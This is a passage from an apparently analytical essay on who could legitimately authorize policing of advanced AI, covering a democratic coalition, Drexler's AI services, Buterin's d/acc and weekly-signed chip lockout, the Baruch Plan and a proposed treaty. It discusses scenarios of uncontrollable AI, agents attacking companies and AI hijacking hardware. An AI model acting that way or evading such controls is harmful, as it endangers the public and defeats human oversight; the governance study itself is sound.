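Tegmark's plan also conflicts with his view that all of humanity should have a say in its future. Once the United States and China had adopted their standards, he would have them jointly "strong-arming" the rest of the world into doing the same. Kenya would have no more say under his plan than under the entente, and one of the two governments imposing the rules would be an autocracy.

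### Ryan's objection

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) responds to the June essay. He agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but thinks controlling a global risk requires two things a closed group will struggle to provide.

One is verification, because inspectors have to see what is happening wherever the danger is, but a coalition has the best access to the countries it already trusts. The other is legitimacy, which Ryan thinks requires that the people expected to follow the rules had some part in shaping them. He points out that developing countries appear in the essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyberdefenses and hospitals that could not cope with a major outbreak. He adds that democracies have the most to lose by excluding others, because their standing to make rules comes from letting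 people take part.

Ryan uses the nuclear age as a model. Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons, but the institutions built around those weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, included rivals as well as friends. The comparison is useful but makes the treaty seem a little fairer than it is. Most countries joined, but on unequal terms, since five states could keep their weapons while the others promised never to acquire any.

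Amodei's September essay partly meets the demand for verification, since he now wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments and check that they comply. It does much less for legitimacy, because talks between the United States and China would bring in the one country outside the coalition strong enough to insist on a place, but leave out most of the countries Ryan is concerned about.

### What supporters can reply

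The practical reply is that universal bodies deadlock. Ryan himself describes how countries spent a decade negotiating a way to verify the treaty that bans biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and withdrew from the talks. He concludes that work on verifying AI agreements should start early. A supporter of the entente could just as well conclude that one powerful state can block everyone, while a coalition needs only willing countries and can admit others later. Some people would similarly let a group of democracies act when a veto blocks the UN Security Council.

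This is a good reason for willing countries to set common standards among themselves without waiting. It is a weaker reason to impose those standards on others, especially when the state that would lead the coalition blocked the wider agreement. Otherwise, the United States could gain a right to act alone by refusing to join a wider agreement.

The more serious reply is that an autocratic lead might never end. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He fears that the leader could keep pulling away, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Nuclear weapons might not protect the countries that are behind if AI could find submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. Even if several powers stayed roughly level, each could use AI to repress its own population so thoroughly that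 nobody could overthrow it. If he is right, waiting for the whole world's permission may leave people permanently under governments that rule without their consent.

A coalition could defend some unauthorized action on the ground that it protects people's future ability to give or refuse permission. But Amodei also hopes that the democracies can turn their AI superiority into a "durable advantage". Voters and courts inside the coalition might be able to correct its mistakes, but countries outside it would have no such means. For them, a permanent democratic lead could be about as hard to escape as anyone else's.

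Amodei and Tegmark also fear different permanent outcomes. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought they mainly disagree about whether lasting authoritarianism or loss of control over AI is the greater danger. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it.

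The case for the entente depends on how much it would change each risk. Suppose that without it the chance of losing control is 15 percent and the chance of permanent autocracy is 60 percent, and that the two outcomes are equally bad and mutually exclusive. If the entente raises the first figure to 25 percent and halves the second, the total risk falls from 75 percent to 55. If, as Tegmark fears, racing makes loss of control the likely result, and the first figure rises to 80 percent, the total risk increases even if the entente eliminates the risk of autocracy. Neither calculation includes the possibility that the coalition wins, keeps its lead and then stops answering to its own voters.

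## The view that purely defensive tools need no mandate

A developer or coalition that polices the world needs authority over people who never agreed to it. If hospitals, power grids and computer networks everywhere were very hard to attack, the world would need less policing, and it would matter less who had the right to do it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants to use AI to build strong defenses before dangerous AI agents arrive. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that let people defend themselves without relying on a central protector.

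### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler starts from the systems AI developers actually build, which perform tasks such as translating a text. Earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single machine mind pursuing its own goals. Drexler calls performing a task for someone a service. AI research also consists of tasks, so developers can automate it bit by bit, until AI can supply almost any new service on request. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, though no single system would need goals that covered the whole world.

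Drexler quotes Soares' worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. With AI services, by contrast, one system might model cells, another design experiments and another compare the costs of rival proposals, while regulators, legislators and patients kept the powers they have now. Drexler expects human leaders to keep making the big decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. The decision to shoot down a missile may come too fast for human judgment, but governments plan nuclear strategy over years, which leaves time for people to decide.

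Agents would still exist under Drexler's model. In a talk published by the conference series EA Global (2018), he calls them useful products but not central. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), label the approach "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so he was predicting how developers would work as well as recommending it. Four years later he thought the model still fit reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not foreseen. But developers have also built many agents and found customers for them. Someone who wants an AI to earn money unsupervised has little use for a collection of separate services.

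### A world prepared for hostile agents

Drexler's argument about security depends on comprehensive AI services arriving before superintelligent agents. People could then use the services to prepare without such agents interfering.

Drexler builds on a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a superintelligence might gain "superpowers" in areas such as hacking and strategy. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Drexler points out that an agent could therefore be far more intelligent than any person and still have no superpowers, if the defenders had comparable AI and more resources.

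The preparation would begin with simulations in which AI systems compete as attackers and defenders. The simulations would err on the side of making attacks work, but would give the defenders far more resources, as they could have in reality. People would then deploy the defenses that won by a wide margin, well before anyone needed them. After that, the security services would watch for physical threats and act to stop them. They would need enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical harm that any untrustworthy actor could do. If this worked, it would protect people whatever a hostile agent wanted, so nobody would first have to work out how to give every AI good values.

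Drexler prefers purely defensive tools to having one trusted AI take control of the world. He thinks nobody could define human values in a way most people would accept, and that an attempted takeover would provoke powerful actors to strike first. A developer attempting a pivotal act could provoke a similar response.

But Drexler's plan goes well beyond giving people tools to protect themselves. His security services would monitor people who had not asked for them and sometimes limit what those people could own. He acknowledges that crude measures might require strong interventions or tight limits on physical resources, and hopes that good design would allow milder ones. A biologist who wanted to build a private laboratory might have to accept inspections or go without some equipment, even though she had adopted none of the tools. The services would be deciding what she could do with her own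 property, which is closer to stopping other people's projects than to sharing protective tools.

Drexler names no operator for the services. He says they should be impartial and compares them with police, military intelligence and arms control, but those all have identifiable governments behind them. He also says that automated AI research could remain spread among many groups or become concentrated in one leader, and that policymakers might have reasons to favor either. Concentration would make central control easier, while dividing complementary abilities among several organizations could make them depend on one another and let each see what the others were doing. The operator could therefore be a company, the United States, an alliance or a group of rivals.

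He also leaves the operator's mandate open. He lists questions that his analysis raises but cannot explore, including how to enforce security physically, how firmly to entrench constitutional orders and how different systems of law could coexist. People would need answers to most of these before they could sensibly authorize anyone to run the services. A Kenyan, for instance, would want to know who decides that a laboratory in Nairobi is dangerous, where its owner can appeal and how the operator could be dismissed.

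Events since 2019 have also made the timing look less favorable. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, before anybody had built defenses like Drexler's. Those agents were much weaker than the ones he had in mind, so strong defenses might still arrive before the most dangerous agents do. But defenders already have to prepare while agents are attacking companies.

### Why rivals might accept it

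Drexler also thinks rival powers might cooperate, because advanced AI could make the world so much richer that nearly every party would prefer a peaceful share to a fight over the whole. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler calls futures that come close to this on a huge scale "Paretotopian."

Suppose two blocs each own half the world's wealth, and AI can multiply the total by 100. If they share the gains equally, each becomes 100 times richer. If one conquers the other, it becomes 200 times richer. Suppose too that every tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same amount to a bloc, since the first extra billion usually matters more than the hundredth. Sharing is then worth 2 tenfold increases, and conquest about 2.3. Even if war destroyed nothing and the loser stayed as rich as it is today, a bloc would need to be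 roughly 87 percent sure of winning before war became the better choice. Real wars are far more destructive, so the true figure would be higher.

This is a good argument against fighting over wealth, but governments also fight over power, and AI cannot give every government more power than its rivals. If China's leaders expect the United States to use its new riches to overthrow them, becoming 100 times richer may not reassure them. Impartial security services could calm that fear, but peace would then depend on an operator both sides trust, and Drexler has not said who that would be. In his report, he suggests only that powerful, risk-averse actors might come to see their interests as aligned well enough to produce widely approved outcomes.

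Preferring an outcome to conflict is also different from authorizing it. Someone who hands a wallet to a robber prefers that to being shot, but has not authorized the robbery. The Paretotopian argument is stronger if people compare the proposed future with their lives now, rather than with a war that the proposer might start. The argument also needs to include weak countries, because powerful ones can agree among themselves and exclude them without risking war.

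### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin set out his program in *My techno-optimism* (2023), written the month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it is costly, but he thinks people should choose which kinds to speed up. He calls the program d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. He lists several kinds of defense:

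- physical infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that has kept Ukraine connected during the war;
- biological defenses, including cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that people can make locally;
- cyberdefenses, such as hardened operating systems and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are;
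- defenses against false information, such as Community Notes, which adds notes to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

Buterin distinguishes cyber defense from information defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone agrees that a thief who breaks into a bank account is an attacker, but people sincerely disagree about which political claims are false. A tool that labels false claims therefore has to rely on somebody's judgment. Buterin likes Community Notes partly because it combines the judgments of people who usually disagree.

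He distrusts a single protector, complaining that too many plans involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His example is OpenAI's board, whose members tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and refused to explain their reasons in any detail until employees threatened to quit en masse. He also thinks AI would make a bad protector much harder to escape. Even large empires had remote places where their rulers could not watch everyone, but AI surveillance could reach those too. Like Anthropic, he worries that AI could replace soldiers who might refuse a dictator's orders.

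In *d/acc* (2025), his follow-up essay, Buterin adds that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He cites Covid, saying that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so the delay is the better example. A single protector that made a similar mistake about AI could impose it on everyone.

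Buterin also polled social media users on whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or give one group a monopoly with a ten-year head start. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. The polls were small and the respondents were not representative of the world's population, so the results are at most weak evidence that people would not automatically see an international monopoly on AI as legitimate.

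Buterin has continued to oppose AI that acts with less human involvement. After a developer described building an AI agent, he replied in February 2026 that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. His preference for tools that keep their users closely involved resembles Drexler's preference for services with limited tasks.

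### An emergency brake on AI chips

Critics of Buterin's first essay argued that d/acc would take too long. They said good defenses might be ready in fifty years but superintelligence might arrive in six, so somebody also had to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin found this criticism the most compelling, so in his 2025 essay he asks what regulation he would support if the danger were great and perhaps only five years away.

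He would start with legal liability. People who used AI to cause harm would have to pay for it, and so might the companies that built the AI or offered it as a service. He also suggests making owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. This would give hospitals and factories a strong reason to secure their computers, but it would make the protection less voluntary, because owners who refused it might be ruined by lawsuits. A legislature would also have to make owners liable in the first place.

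If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In one version, manufacturers would fit a trusted chip to industrial-scale AI hardware but not to consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties.

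The signatures would be the same for every device. They would work like a weekly password read out on public radio, which the bodies could not broadcast to the American military without a laboratory in Brazil being able to hear it too. Buterin suggests that the chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls. There would then be no practical way to approve one device without approving all the others. If a government simply ordered data centers to shut down, it could exempt its own army, and he thinks this design would make such exemptions much harder.

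*d/acc* contrasts the scheme with export controls, which it says depend on trusting one's own side and not the other. If the world has to limit computing power, it favors limiting everyone equally. Equal limits are an advantage over the chip controls in the entente strategy.

d/acc still needs an authorizer here. Somebody would have to require manufacturers to install the lock, and the three bodies would then decide every week whether the machines could run. Data center owners could not opt out and keep operating, so this is a restriction on inputs that covers everybody. Applying a rule equally makes it fairer but doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. Buterin doesn't name the three bodies or say who could appoint and remove their officials.

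The requirement for all three signatures also gives each body a lot of power. In the UN Security Council, a permanent member's veto usually leaves things as they are. Under Buterin's scheme, one refusal would shut down most of the world's AI. That helps if only one body recognizes an emergency, but a single body could also extract concessions by threatening not to sign, or cause a shutdown because hackers had disabled its systems. Requiring only two signatures would reduce those risks, but two complacent bodies could then keep the machines running despite the third's warning.

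Ruling out exemptions also has drawbacks. During a pause, a hospital that relied on a locked data center to read its scans would lose that service. Defenders would lose computing power too, since the AI that finds and repairs software flaws often runs on the same kind of hardware. Only machines the lock did not cover would keep running. The signers could not reserve them for urgent work, and an attacker who had one could keep using it.

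Buterin presents the pause as a stopgap. He expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today, so the pause would eventually fail to prevent much of the danger. People would have to use the time to build better defenses, and he thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

### What free adoption can justify

Much of the appeal of defensive technology comes from the principle that a tool needs no permission from outsiders if people adopt it freely and it harms no one, though neither Drexler nor Buterin bases a whole theory of authority on free adoption. Authorization matters when somebody imposes a decision on others. A school in Jakarta that installs air filters imposes nothing on Singapore, so it does not have to ask Singapore first.

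The principle is sound, but it covers only tools that people can really refuse. Buterin wants crypto wallets and browsers to include protection against scams by default, so many people would receive it without choosing it. Their use of it would still be fairly voluntary if they could find out what it does and switch it off. It would be much less voluntary if their bank closed the account of anyone who switched it off.

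The tool must also leave other people no worse off. Air filters easily meet this condition and may even protect the neighbors. The condition is harder to meet for software that finds security flaws, because attackers can use the same program. Even a good lock may lead a burglar to break into the house next door instead.

Free adoption can keep the world safe only if enough people also choose to take part, and how many is enough depends on the threat. *d/acc* describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042 in which 60 percent of people wear masks when their air testers detect the virus and stay home if they are infected. Suppose air filters have already reduced the number of people each patient infects to two. If 60 percent of patients then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, even if the other 40 percent refuse to cooperate.

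AI development may leave less room for failure. If 99 laboratories adopt good safety practices and the hundredth builds an AI that nobody can control, the world's safety depends on whether its defenses can contain that AI. Buterin himself doubts that ordinary tools could. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that someone will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government can stop every small group, and that people using hand-operated tools could not compete with it. He proposes connecting people more closely to computers, starting with brain-computer interfaces and perhaps ending with uploaded minds. He acknowledges that these steps worry some people, partly because they are irreversible.

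Defenses also have to arrive in time. Buterin is encouraged that deliberate effort, helped by newer technology, has reduced smog and damage to the ozone layer, both of which earlier technology caused. But people had decades to notice those problems and respond. Buterin recognizes that an AI that turned on humanity might leave no survivors to build the next version.

Some threats would remain even if good defensive tools were free and ready today. A company that leaves its computers unprotected may endanger everyone else, because an AI can hijack those computers to launch attacks. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and giving civilians better air filters will not persuade a general to give up a dangerous weapon he wants. A repressive government may also stop its people from adopting the tools by banning encryption and imprisoning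 those who use it.

Buterin concluded from advising Gitcoin Grants, a program in which the public helps decide how much funding each project receives, that it is very hard to design decentralized ways of handling the harm some people do to others. After some of the money went to social media influencers whom part of the community disliked, he proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. In his view, this difficulty is why even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. A board that did this for AI would need authority over everyone it restrained, including people who had not joined any such organization.

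## The view that only an international body can authorize it

Supporters of an international body think that only an institution representing everyone can authorize someone to police AI for the whole world. An AI catastrophe could kill Kenyans as easily as Americans, and a remedy strong enough to prevent one would bind both. If Americans alone choose the remedy, they also choose which risks Kenyans run and which restrictions Kenyans live under, and they will probably weigh their own fears more heavily than anyone else's. The argument draws on the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It also assumes that governments can build such an institution, which they first tried to do for the atomic bomb, and that it could act in time.

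### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them, dispose of those it had and give the authority its technical knowledge.

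Baruch took most of this from an earlier State Department report, but he added a rule that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for secretly working on a bomb. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. Without the rule, the strongest countries, which were also the most likely to build bombs, could have broken the agreement and vetoed their own punishment.

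The Soviet Union also had good reasons to refuse. Most UN members then sided with the United States, so without its veto the Soviet government could expect to lose every important vote. It would have had to admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before they settled the details of control, and he insisted on keeping the veto. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

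A better offer might not have helped, because Stalin was already trying to build a bomb and American leaders did not want to give theirs up until they were sure nobody else could make one. But the quarrel over the veto would arise with almost any leaders. A body cannot restrain its strongest members if they can veto its decisions, but without a veto, those of them who expect to lose the votes will stay out.

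### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom made a strong case for global enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb by passing a current through metal held between two sheets of glass. Physicists were lucky that a bomb needs rare materials and large factories. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.

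Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary, and a few people would use a terrible weapon. Since nobody can hope to reform all of those few, he concentrates on much better policing within countries and a world authority able to make countries comply.

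The policing could be very intrusive. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software would look for signs that the wearer was making a forbidden weapon and send suspicious recordings to an officer. He knows this sounds sinister, and he warns that a tyrant could take over such a system. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance, though other reasons may outweigh it.

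Advanced AI could come close to Bostrom's easy bomb, because anyone can copy a finished model once it leaks. But his argument shows only that enforcement would have to reach everywhere. A single country with enough power could enforce rules everywhere, and so could a company after a pivotal act. Supporters of an international body also need the argument about representation, because it explains why the enforcer should be accountable to people outside its own organization.

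Even a representative enforcer might be hard to restrain. Rost discusses subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a problem should handle it. It favors a global body for problems that no country can solve and should keep that body out of everything else. But Rost expects that a governing AI that outperforms every human institution would face constant pressure to take on more. The officials of a world agency with such an AI would probably feel the same pressure.

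### Making the case and answering for it

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to authorize preventive war without creating a world government. In a preventive war, states attack to stop a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Under the proposal in *The Preventive Use of Force: A Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2004), states that want to attack must argue their case before the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterward. If the Council blocks the request, they may take it to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures. States that wrongly opposed an attack would face penalties, as would those that wrongly launched one.

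Suppose American, British and Japanese intelligence agencies conclude that in eight months a company abroad will finish training an AI that nobody will be able to control. The three governments have an AI that could break into the cooling system of the company's data center and ruin the chips. The country where the data center stands has signed no AI agreement, and its government says the project is harmless.

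The three governments would have to show that the danger is of the right kind. In *Grasping neither war nor peace*, a critique of the proposal, Banta (2018) reports that Buchanan and Keohane look for a planned wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. The company plans no such act and only wants to sell a product. But Buchanan also writes of people who wrongfully impose a dire risk on others, and a reckless developer could fit that description.

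The three would also sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, accepting the review and its penalties. They might pay a deposit into escrow so that they could not refuse to compensate the victims of a mistake. The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement to settle the hostage crisis in 1981.

Then the three would present their evidence to the Council. The Council could check records of chip purchases and electricity use fairly easily, but it would have much more difficulty establishing how an unfinished AI will behave, so it would mostly be comparing forecasts. A public hearing would warn the company, which could copy the half-trained model to another country overnight. A closed hearing would reduce that danger but keep independent experts from testing the evidence. Either way, the host government would have a chance to offer inspections, which might make the sabotage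 unnecessary.

Eight months would probably be enough for all this if the procedure already existed. But creating the procedure could take years, and it would be useless if the agencies discovered the project only eight days before completion.

Suppose Russia vetoes the request. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it disables the Council when action might set the great powers against one another. On that view, the three governments should stop. Buchanan and Keohane would let them take the request to the democratic coalition instead, so that one permanent member could not protect a dangerous project indefinitely. But the three would be asking friendly governments, and the host country might have no vote. Critics whom Banta discusses object that this arrangement gives some states special rights to govern others.

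Buchanan and Keohane later doubted the coalition too, because China and Russia would probably treat it as a military alliance against them. They preferred agreements in which a democratic state names in advance which countries may intervene on its territory and under what conditions. A government could likewise allow named partners to disable a runaway AI system within its borders. This would be authorization in the full sense, but it would not help with a government that supports the dangerous project.

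If the coalition agreed and the three governments ruined the chips, an impartial commission would investigate. If the Council itself had approved the sabotage, the United States and Britain could still veto the commission's findings. *The Preventive Use of Force* therefore suggests that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that they would need the support of nine of its fifteen members and could not be vetoed.

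The commission would need evidence to examine. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, investigators could at least search for the weapons the American government had said were there. But if the sabotage destroyed the half-trained model, it would also destroy the best evidence about whether the model was dangerous. The three governments should therefore have to keep a sealed copy, if their AI can take one. If the commission found that they had misjudged the danger, their deposit could compensate the company and any hospital that had relied on the same data center. If it found they had been right, the states that opposed them might have to share the costs.

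These penalties work better against reckless action than against reckless obstruction, because if the opponents prevail and the AI then kills everyone, nobody will be left to fine them.

Governments might still accept the procedure for practical reasons. Other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved. In the early months of the 2003 Iraq War, which the Council had not approved, the United States was paying more than 80 percent. Buchanan thinks powerful states would submit to review because they want credibility and allies, while weaker states would take part to restrain the powerful ones.

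Critics think this is too hopeful. Banta cites David Luban's fear that any general permission for preventive war would license too many wars, and Richard Tuck's doubt that a review could bind powerful states without something close to a world sovereign. Buchanan replies that such worries justify great caution but do not rule out every preventive war. Banta's own objection is that the proposal neglects the harm that follows a war, including the resentment of people whose country was attacked for something it had not yet done. Sabotaging one data center would cause much less of this harm than occupying Iraq, though the host country could still retaliate or rebuild in secret.

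### What would give a global body the right to rule

The coalition's approval would mean little if the coalition had no right to give it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane rejected several simpler tests for such bodies before proposing their own.

One simple test is whether states have consented, but many governments abuse their own people and have no legitimate authority to pass on. Requiring every state to consent would protect weak countries from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane think this protection does not justify giving a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They add that powerful states are generally more dangerous to weak ones outside international institutions than inside them. This is a good reason not to let a dictator block a useful agency, but it leaves open whether the agency may give him a vote, which it might have to do to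 get his cooperation.

Counting only the consent of democratic states excludes tyrants, but it also excludes everyone who lives under them. Weak democracies may also have little real choice about joining, as Buchanan and Keohane point out about the World Trade Organization. Even when a government signs freely, its voters have very little control over what an official at a distant agency does years later.

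Giving everyone on earth a vote would solve some of these problems, but Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions for world democracy don't exist. There is no worldwide public that regularly argues about common problems, and people have not even agreed that they want a global government.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's "Complex Standard", an institution normally needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, but that consent is never enough. The institution must also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, do more good than any practical alternative, and follow its own rules and goals. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does these things, so it must publish reliable information that independent groups can check. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.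 The institution must also justify its important decisions and let people challenge its aims, including whom it answers to.

Suppose the three governments from the data center case set up a permanent agency to find and disable similar projects, and forty countries join. The agency would start well if the democracies among the forty could later withdraw their consent and bear the consequences of doing so. It would fail to respect human rights if it kept shutting down data centers that hospitals depended on without arranging replacements. It would have trouble showing that it did more good than the alternatives if inspectors could have stopped the same projects peacefully. And if it disabled foreign laboratories but ignored a secret one in California, it would break its own rules.

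Publishing information would be the hardest part. An agency that explained exactly how it found hidden data centers would show other companies how to hide theirs. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness but insist on a strong presumption in its favor. The agency could, for example, publish its reasons months later but immediately give its raw evidence to experts chosen by countries that are not members.

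A powerful agency that answered to the wrong people would also fail the standard. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been quite accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. An AI agency could similarly be fully accountable to the US government while Kenyans had no way to question it. But the standard is a test of institutions, so it would not settle whether the agency should stop a particular project.

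### What exists and what people have proposed

No existing body has a mandate to authorize a stabilizing deployment. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts assess evidence and write reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss AI governance. The panel could help a body like the Security Council judge a disputed forecast, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order anyone to stop. Their mandates also exclude military uses of AI.

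*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the arrangement does not authorize either country to act on a third, and no third country takes part in it.

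Ryan wants the UN to go further. He proposes that the General Assembly start work on verification, and that the states most exposed to biological and cyber threats help set the standards for testing and reporting. A body with broader support than any single coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Ryan does not explain how the body would make the United States or China obey a restriction it disliked, so the problem that defeated Baruch would remain.

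Some researchers want to improve the bargaining position of mid-sized countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It argues that other countries must depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind, unless they pool their computers, data and researchers to build frontier models together. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

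The partnership would protect its members' sovereignty, and its founders would not be asking for power over anyone else. It could still make international authorization more meaningful. A country that can build its own AI is freer to reject a bad agreement, so its consent is better evidence of what it wants. But most poor countries have little computing capacity to contribute and might stay as dependent as before. The partnership would also add another frontier developer, which is a problem if the danger comes from there already being too many.

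*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would stop frontier AI from advancing and postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The treaty would ban training any new model that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Projects between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models that need as much computation as some already in public use, though people could keep using existing ones.

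The coalition would track AI chips and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. A university in Lagos with 20 H100s would have to move them into a monitored facility or give some up.

Scher and colleagues think the agreement must cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that held out could face sanctions, visa bans and a cutoff of chips and chip-making supplies. If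 those measures failed, member countries would disrupt non-members' development of superintelligence.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power lies and makes the agreement easier to change quickly. It also largely avoids Baruch's problem, since neither country could outvote the other. But the university in Lagos would live under rules that two foreign governments could rewrite without asking Nigeria. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to add states with significant power or leverage over AI, and Nigeria may not qualify for a long time.

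They acknowledge that the agreement would also give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and could create openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Under the Complex Standard, the best argument for the agreement is its benefit. If uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a body that prevents it does more good than almost any alternative. Buchanan and Keohane would even excuse an institution for failing one or two of their substantive tests if the alternative were grim enough and the institution had the means and the will to correct the failure. Scher and colleagues could ask for similar patience about consent while other countries joined. But that patience would be hard to justify if the Council could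 disable a laboratory in a country that had refused to sign, without a hearing beforehand or a review afterward. Such an act would still be unilateral toward that country. For these cases, the Council could adopt the 2004 procedure, which would let the country answer the evidence and claim compensation for a mistake. The United States and China would then have to accept reviewers who could rule against both of them.

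## Who decided on access to Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had an AI model, Claude Mythos, that could find serious flaws in software used worldwide, and no public body was responsible for deciding who should get it. Anthropic chose the first users itself. In June the US government overruled the company, and since then the two have shared the decision on terms that neither has fully stated.

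### Anthropic's choice of partners

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from using the model. It also expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to start on repairs at once.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the program through which the company shared the model. The eleven outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

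On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organizations that met its security requirements and maintained code that attackers could use to cause a catastrophe (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

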